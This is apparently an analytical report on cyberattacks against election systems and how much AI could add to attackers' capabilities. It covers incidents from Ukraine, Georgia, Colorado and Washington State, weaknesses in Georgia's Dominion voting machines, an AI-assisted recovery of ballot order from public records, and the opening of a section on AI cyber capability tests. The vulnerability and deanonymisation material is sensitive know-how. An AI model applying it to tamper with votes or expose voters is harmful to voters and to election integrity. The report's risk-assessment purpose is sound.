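On election day, 3 November 2026, Washington's secretary of state, Steve Hobbs, said someone had attacked his office's online map of ballot drop boxes. The state described a sharp increase in traffic that took the page down "for a time", according to KIRO 7's *WA midterm election 2026* (2026). The map was back by midday. The drop boxes did not depend on the map, and there were no reports of anyone being unable to vote.

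An outage like this could still keep someone's vote from being counted. Hobbs said that 72% of the state's voters used drop boxes, and that about 20,000 ballots in the August primary went uncounted because postal problems made them late. A voter who couldn't find a drop box on the last day and mailed the ballot instead would have run the same risk. A long outage that evening would have been more dangerous than one a week earlier.

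Heavy traffic is also weak evidence of an attack. The Center for Internet Security notes that a website can fail simply because many people visit it at once. A drop box map would be busiest on election day. Hobbs may have had better evidence, but he did not describe it to KIRO 7.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*, reported that a state election office saw five spikes in traffic to its drop box locator that day, probably from the same incident. An election office also reported failed attempts to break into its online services. These attempts would belong to the entry stage and resemble those Vermont detected in 2018.

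These accounts are provisional because they date from election day. In Hall County, the District of Columbia and Ukraine, officials' early statements understated what had happened. A quiet intrusion may also have been harder to detect in 2026 than in earlier elections, because the federal cybersecurity agency had pulled back. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reported that the agency was largely absent from several states' elections in 2025.

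A week earlier, a longer outage hit the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law but does not run elections. The commission shut down its web-facing services after hacking attempts, and its electronic filing system went offline at about 10 p.m. on 26 October, according to Silverman (2026), in *Federal Elections Commission Offline After Hacking Attempt*. The system was still down the next day. Political groups could not electronically file the rapid spending reports that the law requires in the last days of a campaign. Voting and counting did not depend on the system, so this was not an attack on election infrastructure as this report uses the term.

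Ordinary breakdowns also caused suspicion. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. Since people made these accusations without any attack, an attacker who wants to create distrust may need to do very little, and it would be hard to measure how much distrust the attack had added.

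### Where skill mattered and where it did not

| Case | Length of outage | Fallback | Effect on voting or counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, deleted files | Nearly 20 hours, possibly longer | Offline backup | Disputed: officials said the system was ready for the vote, but observers partly blamed this attack for the slow results |
| Ukraine, election night | About two hours, with wider delays | Paper protocols, hand tabulation, screenshots | Late results, no sign of changed votes |
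| Hall County, 2020 | At least 16 days | State database and paper cards | Slower checks of absentee ballots |
| Romania, 2024 | None known | Paper ballots and a recount | No sign of a changed count |
| Washington State, 2026 | "For a time" | Drop boxes still open | None reported |

A lack of skill did not limit the attackers who flooded election websites with traffic. In 2022 a DDoS attack made the public websites of Mississippi's secretary of state periodically inaccessible on the afternoon of election day, and The Record's *Mississippi election websites knocked out by DDoS attack* called it the most significant digital disruption of that day. An opinion piece in SC Media in August 2026 listed several such attacks and judged none of them remarkable for its sophistication. An AI model gives little capability uplift to someone who can already rent a DDoS attack.

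But an attack with plenty of traffic can still fail. In September 2025, attackers used thousands of hijacked home routers to direct more than 16 million attack sessions at Moldova's central election systems, according to the same piece. It was the largest attack on the list, and the systems withstood it. Defences against floods therefore limit what an attacker achieves, as do timing and fallbacks.

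The argument about skill does not fit the first two attacks in Ukraine or the one in Hall County, because the attackers had to break in before they could delete or lock anything. AI that makes break-ins easier could matter more for these attacks than for traffic floods. With ransomware, AI would probably help by letting a gang attack more organisations. Even a gang that does not understand elections would then hit more county governments, some of them just before an election.

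The importance of fallbacks is better supported. Paper kept the work going in both Ukraine and Hall County, although each outage lasted long enough to cause real trouble. Russia, where some people vote online, may be a counterexample. UNN's *Cyber specialists of the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (2025) reports that on 14 September 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence attacked the servers of Russia's Central Election Commission to stop online voting, and prevented many Russians from voting. The claim came from a source inside the agency that carried out the attack, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, a flood of traffic reached the last of the five stages without altering any records, because it blocked the website where people cast their votes.

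## Voting machines: laboratory findings and insider access

No public evidence shows that any attacker in the break-ins and outages described so far entered a system that counts votes. Yet computer scientists have been finding serious weaknesses in voting machines for about two decades. Differences in access probably explain part of this gap. Researchers already have the machine and can study it for weeks, while an attacker first has to reach machines that officials are supposed to keep locked up and offline.

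### What researchers found in Georgia

Much of the laboratory evidence is old. Halderman (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, writes that researchers examined many American voting machines 10 to 20 years earlier and found that they tended to have security flaws. In a review for California, he and others found ways to infect one maker's machines with vote-stealing software. California withdrew its approval of those machines, but Georgia used the same models until the end of 2019 without fixing the flaws.

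Georgia then bought ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems, a company since sold and renamed Liberty Vote. These devices print the voter's choices as text and as a QR code. The scanner reads the votes from the QR code, which voters cannot read themselves. A group of voters had already sued the state over its old machines in *Curling v. Raffensperger*, and in September 2020 the judge let their experts examine the new ones.

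Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University received one ballot-marking device and one scanner, set up as they would be for a real Georgia election. They also had the access cards and passwords that poll workers use. They worked under continuous video monitoring and spent about 12 person-weeks on the study.

They found weaknesses in nearly every part of the device that an attacker could reach, and concluded that attackers could use them to change votes and possibly an election's outcome. Their most serious finding was that a single intrusion into a county's central election computer could affect every ballot-marking device in the county. Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had done this in a past election. But nobody had asked him to look for any, according to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting*.

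The study covered one version of the software on one product, the Georgia device, which had passed federal and state certification. Halderman describes it as the first comprehensive, independent study of a widely used American voting machine in more than ten years, so there is little recent evidence about other makers' equipment. The EAC, the federal agency that certifies voting systems, warned that other manufacturers' systems might have similar undiscovered weaknesses (EAC 2022).

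### The federal advisory of June 2022

CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) confirms the findings and lists nine weaknesses, most of them in how the device checks its software or the people operating it. To exploit them, an attacker would need physical access to individual devices, access to the central election computer, or a way to change files before workers load them onto the devices. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses in any election.

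The advisory recommends locks and tamper-evident seals, records of who has handled the equipment, tests before and after each election, and rigorous audits of the printed text on ballots. Dominion told CISA that later versions of its software fixed the weaknesses. Halderman has not had access to the new version, so he could not check whether the fixes work.

A finding of no exploitation is only as reliable as the search behind it. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary Raffensperger Announces Completion of Voting Machine Audit Using Forensic Techniques* reports that an accredited laboratory examined some of the state's machines after the 2020 election and found no sign of foul play. Inspecting software is an imperfect test, though, because malicious programs could disguise themselves on these devices, as CISA warned. The full hand recount of Georgia's 2020 presidential vote is better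 evidence, although it covered only that contest. People read the paper ballots, so barcode changes large enough to alter the result would have made the hand count differ from the machine count.

### The argument over access

Georgia mainly objected that the researchers had been given access a real attacker would lack. In his office's statement *Secretary Raffensperger Calls on J. Alex Halderman to Agree to Release* (2022), Georgia Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, who runs the state's elections, compared the court's order to handing someone the keys and alarm codes to a home. In the same statement, Dominion's chief executive complained that the study had ignored safeguards such as bipartisan staff, poll watchers and audits. Halderman replied that security testers routinely receive passwords, and that an attacker could bypass the passwords anyway.

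Dominion also hired MITRE, a non-profit research company, to review the study. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) accepted that the attacks worked technically but judged all six scenarios "operationally infeasible". It argued that five of them could affect only one device at a time and too few votes to matter. It said the sixth could spread, but only if an attacker had a level of access to Dominion's software and hardware that election offices do not allow. MITRE had no voting equipment to test, and it acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment assumes "strict and effective" control of access.

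Raffensperger relied on MITRE's review when he told legislators that the risks were "theoretical and imaginary". In the Georgia Secretary of State's *Setting the Election Security Record Straight* (2023), he asked whether intruders could get into 2,700 voting precincts and tamper with 35,000 pieces of equipment without anyone noticing. Doing so undetected would be extremely hard, but that is not a good answer to the study's most serious finding. If an attacker can reach every device in a county through one central computer, the number of places to protect is closer to 159, one per county, than to 35,000.

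*Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2025) dismissed the lawsuit because the voters had not shown the kind of injury required to sue. The judge therefore made no findings of fact about the machines, although she wrote that the plaintiffs had identified "substantial concerns" about the system's security. The Georgia Secretary of State (2025) called the dismissal a "resounding vindication" of the state's elections, which overstates the ruling.

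### Coffee County, Georgia

MITRE's assumption had already failed in at least one Georgia county. On 7 January 2021, two months after the presidential election, officials in Coffee County let in computer technicians hired by allies of Donald Trump, who were looking for proof that the election had been stolen. Niesse reports in *Pro-Trump team copied Georgia election data, records show* that the group copied data from an election server, voter check-in computers and ballot memory cards. Halderman says that outsiders had repeated access over weeks, and testified that the software and data reached unauthorised people in the United States and abroad.

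The public learned of the copying in 2022, through the *Curling* lawsuit. Scott Hall, a bail bondsman who was in the office that day, had described it in a phone call to Marilyn Marks, who heads one of the groups suing the state. Marks recorded the call, and the plaintiffs then obtained documents and security video that confirmed Hall's account.

The intrusion featured prominently in the August 2023 indictment of Trump and 18 others in Fulton County (Bower, 2023, *What the Heck Happened in Coffee County, Georgia?*). Hall and Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had helped arrange the copying, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that autumn and received probation. In November 2025 a new prosecutor dropped the case against the remaining defendants, including the county's former elections supervisor.

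### Mesa County, Colorado

In May 2021 Tina Peters, the elected clerk in charge of Mesa County's elections, let an outsider use another man's security badge to attend an update of the county's Dominion system. The outsider copied the election server's hard drive. That August, passwords for the system and copies of the drive appeared online. State officials recognised the passwords as Mesa County's, began an investigation and barred the county from using the equipment again.

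A jury convicted Peters in August 2024, and a judge sentenced her to nine years. *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence* (Riccardi, 2026) reports that she left prison on 1 June 2026 after Trump pressed Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, into commuting her sentence. A commutation shortens a sentence but leaves the conviction in place. *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again* (Slevin, 2026) reports that an elections office in California has shown interest in her.

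In both counties, the people responsible for guarding the equipment gave outsiders access to it. Nobody had to break in over a network, so they skipped the early attack stages and went straight to copying data. There is no evidence that the insiders or the outsiders changed any votes, and that was not their aim. Halderman mentions related breaches in Michigan, but nobody knows how common such access is. The breaches in the two counties came to light because someone talked or published the files, and a more discreet insider might have escaped notice.

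### Access to study a machine and access to tamper with it

An attacker who wants to alter votes needs access to the voting system to study it and develop a working attack, and also needs access to the machines that voters will use, before or during an election. The court gave Halderman and Springall the first kind of access. They did not have to get into a county office, get past its staff, or fool an audit.

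| What the attacker needs | Georgia laboratory study | Someone with a copy of the software | Likely help from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A system to study | Supplied by the court | Has the software, perhaps not the hardware | Little |
| Skill and working time | Two experts, 12 person-weeks | Varies | Possibly a lot |
| Access to machines before a real election | Not needed | Still needed | Little, unless the machines are reachable over a network |
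| A way past paper records and audits | Not tested in practice | Still needed | Little |

The need for access limits uplift, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers can reach voting machines before an election. Of those who do, amateurs have a 10% chance of being able to alter them and expert teams have an 80% chance, so the overall chances are 0.2% for amateurs and 1.6% for experts. If AI raises both groups' technical chances to 95%, both overall chances become 1.9%. The amateurs' chance rises more than ninefold and the experts' by about a fifth, but neither group can get above 2% unless more of them reach the machines.

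AI could widen access if voting equipment were connected to a network. In October 2026 an AI program accessed Georgia state data, which led to a cybersecurity review. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review* (2026), Governor Brian Kemp said the voting equipment is completely offline. Keeping equipment offline hinders remote attackers, but it depends on every county following the rules. Halderman notes that most states, but not all, forbid connecting the central election computer to outside networks.

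Insiders already have access to voting machines but usually lack technical skill. In Coffee County and Mesa County, officials brought in outsiders to copy voting system software, and involving them made discovery more likely. An official with a capable AI model might not need accomplices. No such case is publicly known, but this is probably how AI could most increase the danger to voting machines.

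### Copied software and faster study

The strongest reason to doubt that the need for access will protect the machines is that the Coffee County software has been circulating since 2021. Halderman argues that this software would be enough for someone to develop and test attacks based on the known weaknesses, and perhaps on others that he and Springall missed. The copy is also still current. *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (Groves, 2026) reports that Georgia had not installed an update statewide when it entered the 2026 midterms. Officials had estimated the cost at $15 million, and nobody had funded it. The state had also found in early tests that the new software did not work with its electronic pollbooks.

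Anyone who obtained the software in early 2021 had more than five years to study it before the 2026 midterms, and the laboratory study took only 12 person-weeks. A foreign intelligence service with its own experts would therefore gain little from using AI to work faster. AI matters more for people who have a copy but could not have analysed it themselves, so the uplift is mainly in capability rather than speed.

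An experiment in 2026 offers some evidence of such uplift, though for a different weakness. Crimmins, Springall and Halderman (2024) had described a flaw in Dominion scanners, used in parts of 21 states, that could let someone work out how individuals voted but not change their votes. Max Springer, who has a doctorate in applied mathematics but is not a security researcher, applied the published research to Georgia's May primary with a $20 AI tool and public records (*An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, 2026). Within a few hours he had recovered the order in which people cast 1.5 million ballots, and with further records he matched most of the early in-person voters in one small county to specific ballots.

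Springer estimates that this would once have taken a trained programmer weeks to months, but nobody timed a programmer working without AI, so the baseline is a guess. Crimmins and colleagues had already shown that one central step could be done with pen and paper. Springer does not report confirming any of the matches with voters. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office told Groves that matching a voter to a ballot still involved a fair amount of guessing, and that new instructions to counties to withhold some data should make such matching impossible.

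Springer, a non-specialist, did something that state officials had dismissed as too convoluted for people to exploit. Halderman called it "a bit of a wake-up call" in ABC News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026). Because Springer needed only records that anyone could request, the barrier was skill, which AI largely removed. Someone trying to alter votes would still need access to the machines.

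### How far paper records answer the problem

The other reply to the threat from copied software is that altered machines still leave a paper record. MITRE noted that five of the six attacks would change the barcode on the ballot, which a risk-limiting audit could detect by comparing the count with the printed text. Halderman agrees in principle but considered Georgia's audits too weak, since the law at the time of his study required an audit of only one contest every two years. The state has since gone further, and its officials now cite several audits, including one that read the text of every ballot and produced nearly identical results.

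An audit cannot correct a ballot whose printed text is wrong. Only the voter can catch that error, and many voters don't check. Halderman and his students ran a mock election in which the devices changed one vote on every printout, and only about 6% of participants reported it. University of Georgia researchers watched real voters in November 2020 and found that 51% barely glanced at their ballots, even after poll workers had prompted them. People who mark their ballots by hand, as most American voters do, avoid this problem because no computer prints their choices.

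Even a 6% reporting rate would produce about 60 complaints for every 1,000 altered ballots. That should stand out if officials gather a county's reports in one place, although a poll worker who hears only one or two might attribute them to voter error. But complaints come too late to recover the votes already cast. Halderman points out that if the paper ballots are wrong, officials may have no remedy except to rerun the election.

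## What the incident record shows, and cannot show, about the hard stages

Most known attacks on election systems ended with copied records, locked files or a temporary website outage. This suggests that breaking in is fairly easy and that doing lasting harm to an election is hard. Several organisations have compiled lists of incidents that might test this conclusion, but they mostly wanted to know which countries are attacked and how often. Their lists are therefore much better on those questions than on where the attackers stopped.

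### Counting attacks on elections

In March 2026 Grotto and Narayan published a statistical analysis of 85 foreign cyber-enabled attacks on elections in 34 countries between 2014 and 2020, looking for characteristics that make a country more or less vulnerable. They included influence operations and disinformation alongside intrusions and denial-of-service attacks. A campaign of false social media posts can therefore count as an attack even though it has no entry stage, so the total of 85 is a poor measure of how often anyone got into an election system.

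*Hacking democracies* (Hanson, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, partly separates attacks on voting infrastructure or turnout from other foreign interference. It covers 97 countries that held national elections or referendums between November 2016 and April 2019 and that the democracy monitor Freedom House rated free or partly free. It found foreign interference in 20 countries, but attacks on voting infrastructure or turnout in only six: Colombia, Finland, Indonesia, North Macedonia, Ukraine and the United States.

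Even the group of six includes different kinds of interference. In North Macedonia it was social media activity meant to discourage voting. In Colombia officials investigated tens of thousands of operations that seemed designed to jam the voter registration system, and in Finland someone flooded a service for publishing vote tallies a week before the election. Hanson and colleagues also counted access that attackers gained but never used, such as Russian access to American voter rolls. The institute later searched a longer period, from January 2010 to October 2020, and found reports of foreign interference in 41 elections and seven referendums. The Strategist's *Cyber-enabled foreign interference in elections on the rise* (2020) presents these figures and describes the effect on particular results as difficult to assess.

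The Global Election Monitor, run by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, has a category that fits election infrastructure better. Its 2024 edition has 54 briefs on elections in 50 countries. *Global Election Monitor Codebook* (Asplund and Tucker, 2025) explains that a brief gets the tag "reported cyber-attacks" if public sources report an attack on the electoral authority's own computer systems. Disinformation has a separate tag. The cyber-attack tag does not measure severity, so a phishing email and a stolen voter database would get the same tag. The monitor also leaves out 12 countries whose 2024 elections fell short of its minimum standard for democratic competition, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

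The longest yearly series is in *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2023), by Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment. The report gives the share of national elections worldwide that had at least one reported cyber incident. It also counts incidents against election infrastructure separately from "social engineering", which here means influencing voters, for example with leaked documents or disinformation.

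| Year | National elections with a reported incident | Incidents against election infrastructure | Social engineering incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 10.2% | 3 | 1 |
| 2016 | 15.4% | 2 | 5 |
| 2017 | 17.3% | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 17.7% | 2 | 5 |
| 2019 | 18.8% | 5 | 7 |
| 2020 | 10.8% | 9 | 10 |
| 2021 | 23.2% | 6 | 9 |
| 2022 | 26.4% | 2 | 14 |

The agency's headline figure, a rise in the share of elections targeted from 10% to 26%, doesn't show that attacks on voting or registration systems became more common. There were three incidents against infrastructure in 2015 and two in 2022, with a peak in 2020, when the overall share fell sharply. Because there were only 31 infrastructure incidents in eight years, classifying a few differently would change the trend. The most common type of incident overall was blocking or distorting an electoral authority's website, followed by internet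 shutdowns, which governments usually order.

Comparing editions of the Canadian report is also risky. The Communications Security Establishment's *Cyber Threats To Canada's Democratic Process* (2017) put the figure for 2017 at 13%, but it covered only part of the year and counted countries, not elections. The 2025 edition covers only the use of AI, mostly for disinformation and harassment, so its finding that 27% of elections in 2023 and 2024 were targets should not be read as a small increase on 2022. It does not continue the older series, which therefore stops just before AI models became useful to hackers.

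### How far 14 known attacks got

None of these lists gives the stage at which each attacker stopped, so that can only be estimated from individual cases. Fourteen attacks have public accounts detailed enough to compare. Ten are American: the 2016 intrusions in Illinois, State 2 and State 4; the failed attempt in Vermont; the District of Columbia and Arizona break-ins; the Hall County ransomware; the flood of traffic at Washington State's drop box map; and the insider breaches in Coffee County and Mesa County. The other four are the UK Electoral Commission breach, the break-in at a Romanian mapping server, and two of the 2014 attacks on Ukraine (the deletion of files and the election-night flood of traffic).

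| Stage | How many got through | What stopped the rest | How sure one can be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | All 12 attackers from outside, as far as anyone can tell | Nothing known | Moderately: investigators rarely see this stage separately |
| Entry | 9 of the 10 who had to break in | Vermont's website withstood the attempts | Sure of most individual cases, but not of the success rate |
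| Movement inside the network | Hall County clearly, Ukraine (deleted files) and State 2 probably, State 4 disputed | Possibly a second set of passwords in State 4 | Hardly at all: several attackers had little need to move |
| Action on the system | 9 of 14, possibly also the UK intruders | Failed entry in Vermont, otherwise unknown | Fairly sure of the nine, much less of what else the intruders did |
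| Effect on the election | None known | Backups, paper records and recounts, or the attacker never tried | Fairly sure for paper-based counts, unsure about lasting distrust |

The table supports the usual reading that attackers often got in, but none is known to have done lasting harm to voting, counting or the accepted result. Of the nine attackers in the fourth row, who did something to a system, four copied data, three blocked a service or locked files, and two altered or deleted something (candidates' photographs in Arizona and the files of Ukraine's reporting system). None of the 14 is known to have changed a voter's registration or a vote. Passing the action stage therefore doesn't show that an attacker could change a voter list, because copying one is enough to pass.

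The success rate for entry, nine out of ten, is the least trustworthy number in the table. Failed attempts usually don't make the news, so any collection of public cases will tend to show a high success rate. The Russian operation of 2016 illustrates how much the rate can fall when failures are counted. The operators got into election systems in two states. The Senate Intelligence Committee describes attempts to get in, as opposed to scanning, in about five: Illinois, State 2, State 6, State 10 and State 15 (according to that state's own officials). That would be a success rate of around 40%. The rate is about 10% if measured against the 21 states that DHS first identified, and 4% if measured against all 50, which the operators probably scanned.

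The lower percentages understate how often a real attempt succeeds, because they mostly reflect states where the operators looked around without trying to break in. But the 40% figure is probably too high, because failed attempts are easy to miss. Illinois officials said that hackers had frequently targeted the state's voter database before 2016, but that the 2016 breach was the first they knew of. Nobody has published a count of the earlier failed attempts.

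### How much nine failures can prove

Nine attackers copied, altered or blocked something, and none of them is known to have had a lasting effect on an election. Suppose all nine were trying to, and each had the same chance *p* of succeeding. The chance that all nine would fail is (1 − *p*)⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.28. Attackers could therefore pass the last stage more than a quarter of the time, and nine failures would not be enough to rule that out with 95% confidence. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 failures.

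Most of the nine probably weren't trying to interfere with an election, and seem to have wanted something else, such as money, evidence of fraud or an audience. The two in Ukraine are the clearest attempts to interfere, and both failed. But two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, so they prove almost nothing about how often such attempts succeed.

Security companies nevertheless reason from the absence of known cases. According to TechRadar's *DDoS, data theft, hack and leaks aplenty*, Mandiant thought tampering with voting machines could be very disruptive but rated it unlikely because nobody had observed it in a real attack. That rating is reasonable for the recent past, when few people seem to have tried, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if more people tried or if attackers had better tools.

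The defences are a better reason to think the last stage is hard. Samuel Liles, then a senior DHS analyst, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2017 that American elections had many overlapping safeguards, including different systems in different places, voting machines without internet connections, tests before the vote and audits after it. He thought attackers operating on a large enough scale to change a national outcome would find it "nearly impossible to avoid detection".

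The committee added a caveat that weakens this argument. A small number of precincts often decide national elections, so a sophisticated attacker could get by with a smaller attack by concentrating on places where the margin was already thin. Also, in November 2016 five states voted entirely on machines with no paper trail, and another nine used some of these machines. The lack of evidence of changed votes meant less in those places than elsewhere.

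### Attacks missing from the record

The Senate Intelligence Committee warned that its insight into whether anyone had changed votes or voter files in 2016 was "limited", partly because the states and DHS often disagreed about basic facts. Officials in State 11 and State 18 reported no sign of Russian activity against their election systems, although DHS had indications of scanning in both states. State 5 officials said the operators had scanned an old website and irrelevant archives, but DHS reported scanning of two websites that appeared to be in current use.

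These disagreements arise because the state and local officials who own the systems are best placed to search them for intruders but often lack the expertise or money to do it. Federal agencies have both, but American law restricts what they can do inside the country, so they see little of the incoming traffic. The record can also overstate suspicious activity. DHS staff told the committee that in October 2016 they had deliberately over-reported it out of caution, and many of the internet addresses in that month's alerts had nothing to do with Russia.

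The attacks missing from the record probably differ from the known ones. Anyone can see that a website is down, so few lengthy outages go unnoticed. Data theft is harder to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place, and intruders had access to the UK Electoral Commission's systems for 14 months before staff discovered them. An intruder who gets in and waits is even harder to find. The record therefore probably overrepresents conspicuous attacks and understates how often skilled attackers get in.

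The implications for the last stage are less clear. Disruption severe enough to stop people voting would be obvious, but a list of incidents cannot include a changed result that nobody noticed. Such a result would be very unlikely where officials audit paper ballots properly.

Some attacks may be recorded as ordinary breakdowns, which are common enough to hide them. *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025) found technology failures, procedural mistakes, negligence or human error in at least 14 of the 74 national elections held in 2024. In El Salvador, the electronic results system broke down on election day. The review's summary mentions cybersecurity incidents and data breaches in only two countries, Indonesia and South Korea, though Romania also reported attacks that year.

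When an attack causes a malfunction, the Global Election Monitor's researchers tag the attack and not the malfunction. If nobody recognises the attack, they can only record a malfunction. The Communications Security Establishment warns that investigators cannot always tell a compromised system from one that has simply failed.

### A record tilted towards large countries, and out of date

The list of 14 attacks is heavily American because American officials, courts and journalists have published far more detail than those elsewhere. The international datasets have similar problems. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public cases, tended to favour English-language sources, and probably found more Russian activity than Chinese because Russian methods are easier to detect. They also name Russia as the suspected sponsor of the attack in Finland, although the Finnish authorities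 had declined to speculate about who was responsible.

Grotto and Narayan used the World Power Index, a measure of national power, as one of their variables. *Power, Cyber Interface, and Elections*, from the index's publishers, highlights the finding that powerful countries are more likely to be targets, and concludes that attackers choose countries because they matter, not just because they are exposed. This may well be right, but powerful countries also have more investigators and more foreign press coverage, so some of the pattern could come from reporting. The study's data can't easily separate targeting from reporting, since an attack that nobody reported would not be among the 85 cases.

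Defences also vary. Besenbäck (2025), in *Cyber Security and Elections*, places governments' ability to cope with cyberattacks on a scale from being unable to counter even unsophisticated threats to being able to fight off highly skilled attackers. She argues that this capacity is effective against direct attacks on election systems but less so against disinformation. A government at the bottom of the scale would presumably be easier to attack and less likely to notice an attack. If so, the record contains the fewest cases from the places where entry and movement are easiest.

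Even for the United States, the best-documented cases describe a system that has since changed. When officials began offering states help in 2016, DHS had only four or five teams that could provide it. Lisa Monaco, then the White House homeland security adviser, said DHS initially found an alarming number of voter databases without encryption or backups. In 2018 Congress gave the states $380 million for election security, and by that August nearly all of State 2's counties had joined a network of intrusion sensors. Many of the paperless voting machines are also no longer in use. Federal help grew after 2016 but shrank in 2025. Even an accurate success rate from 2016 would not be a safe baseline for measuring what AI adds today.

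In October 2018, DHS reported a growing volume of malicious activity against election infrastructure, but said it had no complete baseline from earlier years to compare it with. States were sharing more information by then, so some of the growth may have come from better reporting.

### Did the attackers fail, or choose to stop?

An attacker may stop at a stage without finding it hard, and this is the biggest difficulty with inferring bottlenecks from past incidents. Illinois is the best example. DHS staff told the Senate Intelligence Committee that, with the access they had, the intruders "almost certainly could have done more". The staff called the reason they didn't an open question. The staff suspected that the Russians wanted to undermine confidence by showing that they could get in, in which case they had no need to alter the records.

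The committee offered three readings of Russian intentions. Russia may have planned to exploit weaknesses in 2016 and then decided against it for unknown reasons. It may have been gathering information, as intelligence services routinely do. Or it may have been compiling a list of options for later. Andrew McCabe, the former deputy director of the FBI, leaned towards patient espionage. In his view, the Russians collect what they can and, even if they fail the first or the fifth time, keep trying until they can return and do it effectively.

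The election result may also help explain why the operators stopped. American intelligence agencies reported that Russian diplomats were ready to publicly question the validity of the result, and that pro-Kremlin bloggers had prepared a Twitter campaign for election night because they expected Hillary Clinton to win. If the operators had been keeping their access to support claims of a rigged election, they no longer had much reason to use it after she lost. No public evidence confirms this explanation, but it shows how an attack can stop for reasons unrelated to security.

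Attackers' choices are also hard to separate in principle from the difficulty of an attack. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2016, told the committee that any one voting machine was fairly vulnerable, but that secretly changing a national outcome would be "incredibly difficult". He thought undermining confidence was much more achievable and that a sensible attacker would do that instead. On this view, the Russians did not want to change votes partly because they did not expect to succeed. The Communications Security Establishment says attackers prefer to influence voters for similar reasons: they have more targets, need fewer custom-made techniques, can hire outside firms and can more easily deny involvement. They may also think influencing voters is less likely to provoke retaliation.

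Why attackers stopped matters for estimating uplift. If they stopped because they had what they came for, AI would not have taken them any further. If going further looked too hard or too expensive, AI that made it easier or cheaper could change their minds, and a stage at which nobody has visibly failed could still be a bottleneck. If they feared retaliation, AI would weaken that fear only if it made attacks harder to trace. Attackers are already hard to identify, and 85% of the incidents in the Canadian count for 2022 had no known state sponsor.

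States' restraint may also be a poor guide to how others would behave. In November 2024, American officials said they had seen foreign attempts to influence voters but none to hinder voting (The Washington Times, 2024). The newspaper also quoted an intelligence memo from that October, which warned that hacktivists, cybercriminals and terrorists "may have lower thresholds" for attacks than states do. The memo mentioned that criminals seeking a ransom could disrupt an election by accident. Groups like these have mostly lacked the skills of an intelligence service. If AI supplies those skills, the groups most able to attack an election may include some with less reason than states to hold back.

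### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An attacker who stopped short may have lacked the ability to go on, may not have wanted to, or may have met a defence that worked. The first and third explanations overlap, since a barrier that stops an amateur may not stop an expert. Telling them apart is still useful, because AI might greatly help an attacker who could not get past an ordinary barrier, but not one who was stopped by a hand count of paper ballots.

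| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Closest known case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of ability | Repeated mistakes after entry, at barriers that other attackers have passed | None well documented |
| Lack of intent | Working access, time to use it, and no attempt to change anything | Illinois, 2016 |
| Successful defence | Logs that show a particular safeguard blocking a particular attempt | State 10, 2016 |

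State 10's firewall blocked an attack, and the state gave federal agencies the logs. These are good evidence of a working defence, although the state's IT contractor noted that attackers sometimes launch a conspicuous attack in one place to distract from a quieter attempt elsewhere. The State 4 break-in could also show a working defence, or it could show an unskilled attacker, but it shows neither if the federal account of it is right.

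The Illinois case may be partly one of successful defence. The intruders' restraint suggests that they did not want to change anything, but staff cut them off almost four months before the election. An attacker planning to cause confusion on election day would have had good reason to wait, because early changes give officials time to find and reverse them.

More complete logs would help with cases like this by showing whether an intruder tested the ability to change records and what happened as a result. Evidence from inside the attacking organisation, such as orders or messages disclosed in a prosecution, would help even more. The public version of the Senate report has little of this, partly because the government redacted much of it. A systematic record of failed attempts, including the stage at which each one ended, would also make it possible to calculate success rates, but no public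 dataset provides such a record.

Another approach is to ask people to attack a system, which removes the question of whether the attackers held back. In 2017 the IT director of State 7 led such an exercise on voting machines that the state was retiring. The testers had only an ordinary voter's access. They found a trivially weak password on some of the machines, switched machines into supervisor mode, disabled them, and did enough damage "to call the results into question".

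Like the laboratory study in Georgia, however, the exercise measured only part of an attack. A team could test the rest by attacking a realistic copy of an election office whose staff used their normal backups and audits to recover. If two equally skilled groups tried this, one with AI and one without, the difference in their results would directly measure uplift.

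## Controlled tests: AI models alone and people with AI help

No such trial on a copy of an election office is publicly known. Researchers have run experiments on other targets, either by giving an AI model a goal and letting it work alone or by comparing people with and without AI help. The most striking results of 2026 come from models working alone, so they show what a model can do but don't measure uplift.

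### Isolated challenges

Testers usually begin with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a system with a weakness. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as cryptography or analysing a program, so the results show which skills a model lacks. Google DeepMind wrote 50 challenges for this purpose, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has used 95, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

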